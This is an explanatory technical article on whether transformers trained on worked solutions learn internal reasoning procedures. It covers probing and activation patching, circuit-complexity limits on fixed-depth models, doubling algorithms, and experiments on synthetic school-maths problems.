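# Do larger transformers trained on reasoning traces learn internal reasoning procedures?

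## The question and the concepts it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Almost all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers and produce a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Many of these models now write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and developers train them on many worked solutions to make them better at it. A model might learn from this only how worked solutions read, meaning which phrases tend to follow which. Or it might also learn a general method for solving the problems, one that runs in the numbers passed between its layers and still works on problems unlike those in the training data. Whether this happens, and whether making the model larger causes it, are open questions.

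### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. From there on it holds one vector per token position at every layer, and this vector is the hidden state. Each layer works on it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward step (usually called the MLP) then processes each position by itself. Both steps add their output to the vector that is already there. If $h^{(\ell)}$ stands for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

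$u^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)}$, and then $h^{(\ell)} = u^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}(u^{(\ell)})$.

The hidden state after layer 10 is the starting vector plus everything the first ten layers have added. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, points out that this vector is the only state from which the model can produce the next token. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the latent space of a language model as the family of spaces in which its hidden states lie. In this account, a text becomes a path through that space, and the model then projects the path back into words.

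Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of earlier layers. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be before the model must emit a token. According to Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a standard transformer can get past this limit only by writing a token, because nothing else carries a result from the late layers back to the early ones. The token joins the text, and the next forward pass takes it in at the bottom layer.

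All this assumes that each layer runs once per pass. Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times, and press reports in September 2026 claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

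### Traces, and two things the question can mean

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of written intermediate steps between a problem and its answer. Models train on traces at several stages. In pre-training, they learn to predict the next token of a huge body of text, which includes some worked solutions. In supervised fine-tuning, they do the same with solutions that developers have selected, and developers call this distillation if another model wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and a training update makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable.

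The training signal in all these methods concerns tokens, and the developer does not specify what the hidden states should contain. Any internal computation that makes the right tokens probable will do, whether it is a lookup or a method. Training on traces can change what the layers compute, but each pass still goes through the same number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of serial depth that is set by the architecture, so fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning all leave it unchanged.

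People who ask whether a model has learned to reason internally may mean either of two procedures. One runs while the model writes its trace. Before the model writes the value of a quantity, the computation must determine which quantity comes next, and the hidden states could do this by searching through the problem rather than by imitating the usual order of a solution. The other procedure replaces the trace. The model answers without writing any steps first, and all the intermediate work happens between its first and last layers.

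Writing out reasoning steps and answering immediately make different demands on a model. A model that writes out its steps can refer back to earlier results in the text, so each pass may have little serial work to do, though choosing the right step sometimes requires looking several steps ahead. A model that answers immediately has to fit the whole chain into the passes that process the question and produce the answer. A model could well be good at choosing steps but poor at reasoning without writing them out, so evidence for one ability is weak evidence for the other.

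The terms used in the literature mostly refer to the ability to reason without writing out steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses "implicit reasoning" for multi-step reasoning with no emitted trace. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses "latent reasoning" for multi-step inference in the hidden state, and includes models modified to pass hidden states forward instead of tokens. The appeal is that a hidden state can carry more information than a token. By that survey's count, a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 40,960 bits.

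### What "larger" can mean

Width is the size of the hidden state in each layer, and depth is the number of layers. Extra width lets a model hold more information and do more in parallel, while extra depth allows longer chains of dependent steps. Extra training data, which people often include in scale, changes what the model can learn without changing its architecture.

Sheffield and colleagues give a formula that shows how unequal width and depth are in this respect. They count the longest chain of elementary operations in one forward pass of a standard transformer as roughly

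$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$,

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. Width enters only through a logarithm because a machine can add up $n$ numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and be done in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Take a width of 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens. Each layer then contributes 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 operations to the chain. Doubling the width raises this to 84, a gain of 5%, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the whole chain.

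Depth has grown much more slowly than model size. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that serial depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the active parameters, the trained numbers a model uses in a given pass, so a model with sixteen times the active parameters is about twice as deep. Some models also hold many "expert" blocks and use only a few for each token, so their total parameter count can grow with no change in depth. Models with more active parameters are usually trained on more text as well, since the best-known rule for allocating training compute raises data in proportion to active parameters. When a large released model outperforms a smaller one from the same family, the gain may therefore come from width, depth or data. To separate these effects, experimenters have to hold two of them fixed while they vary the third.

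### Memory, shortcut or procedure

Suppose a model is given A = 3, B = A + 4 and C = 2B, and must find C. It can arrive at the answer, 14, in very different ways.

The network may have memorised the answer to this exact problem during training. With ten possible numbers in each of the three places, there are only 1,000 such problems, and a network can memorise them all. But each additional line that contains a number multiplies that count by ten.

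The model may instead rely on a shortcut, a regularity that gives right answers on familiar data without the computation the task is meant to require. If every line in the training problems refers to the line just before it, the model doesn't need the letters. It can apply the operations in the order in which they appear, (3 + 4) × 2, without looking up B. A model that uses a procedure finds the value of A, derives B, checks which letter the last line mentions and doubles that letter's value. The three approaches give different answers only when the problem changes.

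| Problem | Stored answer | Shortcut | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3, B = A + 4, C = 2B (in the training data) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A = 5, B = A + 4, C = 2B (new numbers) | none | 18 | 18 |
| A = 3, B = A + 4, C = 2A (new structure) | none | 14, wrong | 6 |

Four signs help identify an internal reasoning procedure. First, the hidden states contain the intermediate values, such as the 7, before they contain the answer. Second, the model uses those values to produce the answer, so changing the 7 to a 9 changes the answer to 18. Third, the method also works on unfamiliar problems, such as longer chains or lines in a new order. Fourth, the same parts of the model serve several tasks, so the layers that hold the value of B here also hold the middle result of a word problem about the price of apples. A computation that shows the first three signs across many problems of one kind is already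 an internal reasoning procedure. The fourth sign would be evidence of something broader, because a model could otherwise have a separate procedure for each type of exercise.

The shortcut in the table shows why no single mark is enough. It also computes 3 + 4 = 7 as an intermediate step and uses the 7. A researcher who looked only inside the model, and only on the usual problems, would find an intermediate value that causally affects the answer and might well conclude that the model had learned a procedure. Testing the model on the problem with C = 2A would reveal the mistake.

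Problems can also be unfamiliar to different degrees. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that chain two facts, such as the birth year of Barack's wife. The easier test uses new pairings of facts that the training data had already combined in other ways. The harder, out-of-distribution test uses facts that the model had seen only on their own. A model that has learned a general rule for chaining facts should do equally well on both tests.

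### Reading hidden states and replacing them

Researchers look for intermediate values mainly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some quantity from a model's hidden states. For the problem above, a researcher would run the model on thousands of variants, record the hidden state at the end of the second line, label each with the true value of B, train the classifier on most of them, and test whether it predicts B correctly on the rest. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this at every layer with an 80/20 split, for quantities such as how many brackets are open at a given step. High accuracy at an early layer indicates that the information is already available there.

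A successful probe indicates only that information is available in the hidden state. The probe may do the computation itself. If the hidden state holds the 3 and the 4 separately, even a linear probe can add them and output a 7 that the model never computed. Models also often encode information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the number of the subject, with models whose task did not. The probes did about equally well on both.

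Later work has directly measured the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that distinguishes true from false in a nine-billion-parameter model, splits what it reads into smaller features, and deletes some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent network that solves puzzles. Probes could read many facts about a Sudoku or a maze from the network, but removing the directions they read from had little more effect than removing random ones.

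A failed probe does not show that the answer is absent from a model's hidden states either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which inserted vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three decoding methods had all failed to read the answer.

Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires changing that state. Activation patching does this by replacing the state with one from another input and seeing how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers pick two inputs that differ in one respect, run the model on one and save its hidden states, then run it on the other while overwriting a chosen state with the saved one. They repeat this for every layer and position of interest. In the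 small problem, the saved run could have A = 5, so that B is 9. If pasting its state from the end of the second line into the original run changes the answer from 14 to 18, that state carries information the answer depends on.

The state might carry B, or it might carry only A, with a later layer still to add the 4. A donor problem with A = 1 and B = A + 6, where B is again 7, can help separate these cases. If the state carries B, the answer stays at 14; if it carries only A, the answer drops to 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. This check isn't conclusive, because a state that held the 1 and the 6 without having added them would also leave the answer at 14. Pasting the state into a problem of another type, and checking whether the answer changes to match it, would give evidence about whether the two tasks share parts.

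The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary. The two tests can disagree. For example, if either of two components can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda report that real models contain such backups. After researchers disable one component, another can compensate for much of its loss, about 70% in one study.

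Patching can also mislead in less obvious ways. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that patching one component at a time mixes that component's own effect with its interactions with other components, so some parts of a circuit look more important than they are and others are missed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes patches to part of a hidden state that change the output by activating a direction that was inactive for both inputs. The effect is real, but the model doesn't normally distinguish those inputs this way.

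For these reasons *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, requires evidence from several interventions before anyone claims to have found a circuit. Patching must restore the behaviour, deletion must destroy it, a simpler replacement must preserve it, and the effect must hold on examples not used in the search. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter about how findings are worded. They argue that a probe supports the claim that a quantity can be decoded from a layer, and a patch supports the claim that intervening there changes the output under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that it will still operate on a different kind of problem.

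## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Before looking for a reasoning procedure inside a trained network, it helps to know which procedures its layers could carry out. The fixed number of layers rules out fewer than one might expect, because parallel computation can often replace a long chain of steps with a short one.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists study the limit by comparing a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that data passes through once from input to output. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path, and its size is the number of gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on the input 110011, which contains four ones. The class TC⁰ consists of the yes/no problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth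 that stays constant as the input grows and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Attention adds up contributions from many positions, and a threshold circuit can add many numbers in a constant number of rounds. The feedforward step handles each position separately. A few rounds of gates can therefore replace each layer, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed circuit depth. The proof covers every possible setting of the weights, so better training can't remove this limit.

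TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. Problems seem to fall outside it when each step depends on the previous one in an irregular way. One example is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. A theorem David Barrington proved in 1986 shows that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows the depth of the circuit to grow with the logarithm of the input length. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could track the cups, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

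The same kind of argument applies to graph connectivity (whether there is a path from one vertex to another) and to solving systems of linear equations, though each relies on a different unproven conjecture. Without such conjectures, it is very hard to show that a transformer can't do something. For example, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery spreads through a tree of prerequisite concepts, and has to leave open whether standard transformers can compute this.

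The result also depends on how precisely the network stores numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal allow a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position in the text. Their proof adds numbers exactly and rounds at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) redid the analysis with rounding at each step and recovered the TC⁰ limit for fixed-point numbers. For numbers with a constant number of bits, it found a tighter limit, a class of circuits that can't compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. It left open the case of floating-point numbers whose precision grows with the input.

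Finally, the limit applies to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs. It does not rule out a 32-layer model tracking five cups through fifty shuffles. To find out what a model of a given depth can do on problems of realistic size, one has to look at particular algorithms.

### Doubling

Suppose a text describes a bus line by listing its links in scrambled order. Town 0 leads to town 1, town 1 to town 2, and so on up to town 8. A transformer has to work out where a passenger from town 0 is after eight stops. The obvious method follows one link per layer, so it needs eight layers.

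A faster method updates every town's entry at the same time. Each layer replaces a town's entry with the entry of the town it points to. Town 0 starts out pointing to town 1, and town 1 points to town 2, so after one layer town 0 points to town 2. That same layer also changes town 2's entry to point to town 4, so after the next layer town 0 points to town 4.

| | Entry for town 0 | Entry for town 4 | Reach in hops |
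|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| After one doubling | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| After two doublings | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| After three doublings | 8 | past the end | 8 |

After $\ell$ doublings each entry reaches $2^\ell$ hops ahead, so a chain of $k$ hops needs about $\log_2 k$ doublings, or about ten for a thousand hops. The model has to update every town's entry at every layer, even though the question concerns only one town. Attention suits this well because every position can look something up at the same time.

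The method also works on graphs where paths branch. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, define $B_\ell(i,j)$ to be true if some path of at most $2^\ell$ steps leads from vertex $i$ to vertex $j$. Then

$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)$ is true exactly when some vertex $k$ makes both $B_\ell(i,k)$ and $B_\ell(k,j)$ true.

Their transformer uses two layers for each doubling and 18 layers for everything else. With 32 layers it can do seven doublings, enough for any graph of up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers it can do 31, enough for about 2.1 billion vertices. But the construction also needs a blank position in the input for every triple of vertices, which means about 2.1 million positions for 128 vertices and roughly $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. At 80 layers, input length would therefore limit the size of the graph before depth did.

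Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found a task where doubling takes much less computation. The model reads a string of letters, finds the last earlier occurrence of the final letter, and takes the letter that follows it. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the last *a* before the final one is followed by *b*, so one hop gives *b*. Applying the rule again from that *b* gives *c*. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, constant width and one attention head per layer can do $k$ such hops.

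They then trained small transformers, with 500,000 to 5 million parameters, on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops. Four-layer models learned up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, as the formula predicts. Making the models wider didn't change this. The attention patterns also matched intermediate results that the doubling method would need. Researchers have since found a related algorithm in a network trained to search graphs.

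Sanford and colleagues show that no method can use even fewer layers, as long as the width grows more slowly than the number of hops and a well-known conjecture about parallel computing holds. The conjecture is that computers working in parallel, each with limited memory, need a number of rounds that grows with $\log N$ to tell one ring of $N$ vertices from two rings of $N/2$ vertices each.

### What written steps add

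Each written token gives the model another pass through its layers, and Li and colleagues prove that this removes the depth limit. A transformer of constant depth can evaluate a circuit of any depth with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, one for each gate's output. At each step, attention retrieves the next gate's two inputs, and the feedforward step applies the gate. For the five cups, a trace proportional in length to the number of shuffles is enough.

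Very short traces don't help. If a model writes ten binary tokens before answering, only 1,024 traces are possible, so a parallel circuit can check them all at once, find the one the model would have written, and read off its answer. In general, a shallow circuit can still simulate a model whose trace length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The paper's constructions assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step.

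Li and colleagues also tested the prediction by training transformers on problems such as composing permutations of five objects. Training on traces shows a model the correct intermediate results, and this extra information alone might explain why it does better. To check this, they included a third group of models that had to predict the same intermediate results but never got to read them back as input. On permutations, accuracy without a readable trace was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five options. With the trace, the models solved the task well. On repeated squaring with remainders, another problem that theorists believe is inherently serial, a single layer with a trace was enough.

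Adding layers is sometimes more efficient than writing a trace, though. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer of moderate width has to write at least $k$ tokens to do $k$ hops on the letter-hopping task. Sixteen hops therefore take at least sixteen written tokens with one layer, but none with six layers.

### Parallel shortcuts and how they fail

The cups are an example of an automaton, a system with a finite number of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. An even simpler automaton tracks parity with a single bit that flips on each 1 in the input. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer never needs to run an automaton one input at a time, though that is the natural way to do it.

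This construction also uses doubling, but applies it to the rules instead of the states. If one shuffle moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, and the next moves the cup in place 3 to place 5, the two combined move the cup in place 1 to place 5. The network can compute this combination without using the cups' starting arrangement. It combines neighbouring pairs of shuffles in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on, so the number of layers this method needs grows with $\log T$ for a sequence of $T$ shuffles.

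Some automata have a solution with a constant number of layers. For parity, one attention layer counts the ones and the feedforward step checks whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues use a theorem from algebra to show that such solutions exist whenever the automaton breaks down into simple counters and resettable memory cells. The automaton for four cups breaks down this way, but the one for five cups doesn't, and it has no constant-depth solution if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.

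Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for all of these solutions, not for a statistical regularity that happens to fit familiar data. An exact parallel method gives the right answer on every input it is built for, and a network that ran one would have a real internal procedure. A network that learned only part of such a method could get some of those inputs wrong.

Researchers trained small transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including the one for permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs got above 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Memorisation can't explain this, since the models saw at most a million sequences out of at least $2^{100}$ possible ones. But accuracy fell when the proportion of ones in the parity task moved away from the 50% used in training. It also fell sharply on sequences longer than those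 in training.

Counting would explain both failures. An ordinary feedforward step has no built-in way to tell odd from even, so it has to learn the answer separately for each count. Training would include almost no examples of a count like 80, because 100 fair coin flips almost never give more than 75 heads. Liu and colleagues checked accuracy against the number of ones and found the errors at counts that were rare in training. This supports the explanation, although they don't claim to have identified the networks' full algorithm. A recurrent network, which updates its state after every input, made no such errors. Neither did transformers trained to write out each state, with attention biased towards recent tokens.

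### Width, depth and the length of the trace

For long inputs, a wider model almost certainly can't make up for too few layers. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length. Blank tokens added to the input count as width here, because they provide more room for parallel work without carrying a result back to the first layer. Width does help with other tasks, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that it might matter more than depth for those that mostly require knowledge or split easily into parallel parts.

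They also measured the trade-off. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 that is already as hard as the full cup problem. For each model they recorded the longest sequence, $n$, on which it still reached 95% accuracy. One group had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. With $d$ for the number of layers and $w$ for the width, the results fit the lines

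$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$ and $n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$.

A model with 6 layers and a width of 512 handles about 23 permutations according to either line. Doubling the layers raises this to about 55. Doubling the width raises it to only about 30 and adds more parameters, since the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width. According to the second line, reaching 55 by width alone would require a width of about 11,500. That is far outside the tested range, and the line is based on only four widths, so the exact number is unreliable. Even so, adding layers helps much more than adding width.

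The benefit of extra depth depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that follows one link per layer reaches 10 hops with ten layers and 20 with twenty. One that doubles its reach at each layer reaches 1,024 hops with ten layers and about a million with twenty. Released models with sixteen times the active parameters have only about twice the depth, so that increase in size doubles the reach of the first algorithm and squares the reach of the second.

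Even so, any fixed depth is insufficient beyond some input length. If depth grew with the logarithm of the input length, transformers still couldn't solve some problems, such as linear equations, under standard conjectures. A model can write a longer trace for a harder problem, but its number of layers is set before training, except in looped transformers, which can run more loops on longer inputs.

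### What training finds

Most of these theorems show that a suitable set of weights exists, not that training will find it. Sometimes theory and training agree closely. In the permutation experiment, the trained models needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the sequence length, and the best construction in the same paper needs 4. The letter-hopping models also learned as many hops as the theory allowed. In other cases training falls short. With the right weights, a single layer can compute parity exactly at a given length, yet the trained networks failed on unusual counts. Liu and colleagues also report that training was unstable and that some runs got worse as they went on. When they hid most of the intermediate states from the training data, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while a recurrent network still succeeded.

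Proofs that training succeeds are much rarer. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) gives one for a one-layer transformer that learns from written steps. Each problem is a list of lines such as "b is a after action g", together with a starting value, and the model writes the value of each variable in turn. The feedforward part first learns to apply an action, using one-step problems. Attention then learns to find the line that applies next, using two-step problems. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, leads the two parts to learn these roles. Their result includes permutations of five or more objects, so training on traces can produce a solver for problems that a fixed-depth transformer presumably can't solve in a single pass.

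The network here learns a small procedure that it runs while it writes. It looks up the right line, then applies it. The proof doesn't cover networks that do several steps internally before answering. It also assumes a much simpler form of training, in which only 2 of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix can change, the two parts of the network train separately, and the model always receives the correct earlier values, both in training and when its accuracy is measured.

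How far the procedure extends to longer problems depends on the task. If the actions work like moving the hand of a clock, exactly one action leads from any value to any other. Training on chains of one and two steps is then enough for the model to solve much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. With permutations, the guarantee covers only a fixed multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Many different permutations move an object from place 3 to place 5, so a model that attends partly to the wrong line can still write the right value, and training does little to correct the misplaced attention. This does no harm in a short problem, but a long one has more irrelevant lines, which together draw attention away from the right one.

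The remedy they analyse is to train the model on its own traces. A model that has learned problems of length $2^k$ can also solve problems of length $2^{k+1}$, so its answers to those become the next round's training data. The solvable length doubles each round until there are not enough variable names for longer problems.

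## What models trained on worked solutions compute before they write

Huang and colleagues' proof covers a one-layer network that carries out one step for each line it writes. A deeper network might do more between lines, such as working out which quantities it will need later. Two studies from 2024 looked for such planning in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic problems, so the experimenters knew everything in the training data.

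### School mathematics with a known structure

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a generator of school mathematics problems, called iGSM, and trained models on nothing else. Each problem describes a small world in layers, such as schools that contain classrooms, which contain backpacks. One of the easy problems gives these facts in scrambled order:

- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
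- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers.
- The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the film studio's messenger backpacks plus Central High's film studios.

Two more sentences define how many film studios and dance studios Riverview High has. The question is how many backpacks Central High has.

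The problem doesn't state the total number of backpacks in a film studio. The model has to learn from many problems that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, then add their numbers here. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, which keeps large numbers from causing mistakes. The written solution goes as follows.

| Quantity | Computation | Result |
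|---|---|---|
| Daypacks per dance studio | given | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks per film studio | given | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| Daypacks per film studio | 13 + 7 = 20, then 12 + 20 = 32 | 9 |
| Backpacks per film studio | 9 + 13 | 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

This counts as seven operations because the fourth row takes two. The generator first creates a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it, and then writes the text from the graph. This lets a program check every line of a model's solution. The training solutions include only quantities that lead to the answer, so Riverview High doesn't appear in the table.

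The main model had 12 layers and a width of 768, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It trained on problems with up to 15 operations in the medium version of the data and up to 21 in the hard version. To estimate how much there was to memorise, Ye and colleagues removed the numbers, names and irrelevant facts from the solutions and counted the templates that remained. They found at least 7 billion for 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for 21. Training on the medium version took about 39 billion tokens, or fewer than six tokens per 15-operation template, so the model can't have memorised them all. Ye and colleagues also tested the model only on templates they had kept out of training.

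### Solutions longer than any in training

Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every line was right. The model was trained on problems with at most 15 operations. It solved 99% of new problems with 15 operations and 77% of those with 23. The 12-layer model trained on the hard version solved 84% of problems with 32 operations in the better of two training runs.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the medium experiment with the same recipe. Their model did about as well as the original on problems with 15 operations but much worse on longer ones.

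| Accuracy (%) | 15 operations | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, every line correct | 99.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 76.8 |
| Replication, answer and every line correct | 98.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Replication, correct answer | 98.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| Trained without traces, correct answer | 24.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 17.7 |

Doubling the training raised the score from 39.7% to only 41.3%. The reason for the gap is unclear, and results on the longest problems vary a lot. Two runs of the same recipe differed by about ten points in answer accuracy at 23 operations. But the replication supports the claim that these models can solve problems longer than those they trained on. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. On the longer problems, the model trained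 without traces did little better than that, while the model trained with traces did far better.

The replication also found that a correct answer became weaker evidence of a correct solution as problems got longer. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6%, or 750 cases, at 23 operations. Most of these 750 cases have a simpler explanation than the model getting its answers by some hidden route. In 352 of them, the checker couldn't parse the solution. In 234, the model used the wrong quantities in a step but still got the right value, which happens easily when there are only 23 possible values. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake.

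The model trained without traces provides better evidence of hidden computation. It correctly answered 98% of problems with five operations, 85% with eight and 58% with ten. So a twelve-layer model can do several dependent operations without writing any of them down, although memorised patterns are also more likely to help on short problems. Puduppully and colleagues then trained a model on traces in which they had shuffled the tokens of the first 10% of sentences. It matched the model trained on normal traces at every problem length, even though none of its own traces was valid. With the first 30% shuffled, accuracy on 20-operation problems fell from 83% to 44%. Models apparently don't need a readable opening to the solution, but they still need most of the written steps for long problems.

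### Leaving out what the question doesn't need

In Ye and colleagues' tests, the model's correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary quantities, even on problems longer than those in training. A model could also reach the right answer by computing every quantity as soon as its inputs were available. Leaving out the unnecessary ones seems to require working backwards from the question before writing, and Ye and colleagues take the omissions as a sign that the model plans.

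Puduppully and colleagues dispute this because the training solutions were themselves minimal. When they trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, its solutions to 15-operation problems included, on average, 2.45 of the 2.66 unnecessary quantities available. Training therefore determines whether a model writes short solutions. That doesn't explain how a model trained on short solutions identifies which quantities to leave out when solving a new problem, which is the ability that interested Ye and colleagues.

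Their second objection is that the test was too easy, because half of the 20-operation problems contained no unnecessary quantities. But their own experiment supports the original claim on this point. When they generated problems that typically had 6 to 11 irrelevant sentences, only about 1% of the correct solutions included anything unnecessary.

A more serious problem is that the training questions are always about the final quantity in the main chain the generator builds. A model could therefore learn to follow that chain without checking which quantity the question is about. To test this, the experimenters kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. For example, if the Central High question were about the daypacks in each film studio, the last two rows of the solution would be unnecessary.

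With these new questions, the share of correct solutions containing something unnecessary rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on ordinary 20-operation problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on those with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities computed were on the chain to the original answer, although that chain contained only 18% to 28% of those available. So the model had learned a tendency to follow that chain from its training data. Still, more than 90% of its correct solutions were minimal. Some of these may not require planning. In the daypack example, a model that followed the chain to the original answer and stopped at the requested quantity would also produce a minimal solution.

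### Six probes

Ye and colleagues also used six probes to look for the plan in the hidden states. The examples below come from the Central High problem. The last four examples describe the moment just before the model writes the final step.

| What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|
| Does the answer need this quantity? | Riverview High's film studios: no |
| Does one quantity depend on another, directly or through others? | Central High's backpacks on the dance studio's daypacks: yes |
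| Has the solution already computed it? | Central High's backpacks: no |
| What is its value? | Backpacks per film studio: 22 |
| Could the next line compute it? | Riverview High's film studios: yes |
| Could the next line compute it, and does the answer need it? | Riverview High's film studios: no |

To run a probe, Ye and colleagues cut the text off at the chosen point and added the name of the quantity, or of both quantities for the dependency probe. A linear classifier then made its prediction from the hidden state after the last layer. They froze the model's weights but trained a small adjustment to its input vectors to help it handle the unfamiliar format. As a control, they trained the same probes on a transformer with random weights. The trained model gave clearly better results on all six tasks, except on some of the hardest long problems, so the classifier and the adjustment alone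 are unlikely to explain these results.

Before the model began writing its solution, the probe predicted which quantities were needed with 99.8% accuracy on 15-operation problems and 94.7% on 23-operation ones. So the information a plan would require is available at the start of the solution.

More surprisingly, the dependency probe was accurate even at the end of the problem, before the question. Always predicting "no" would have scored 83%, so Ye and colleagues reported accuracy separately for pairs with and without a dependency. It was around 99% for both, even for quantities the question would not need, whose relationships the training solutions never spell out. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out the whole dependency graph in advance, and call this perhaps the first evidence of a language model learning a skill beyond what its training data required.

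The skill may be more useful than that. When a problem ends with the question, the model has only a fixed number of layers to use after reading it, so it benefits from doing preparatory work earlier. But the probe was almost as accurate on problems that began with the question, where the model could have considered only the relevant quantities.

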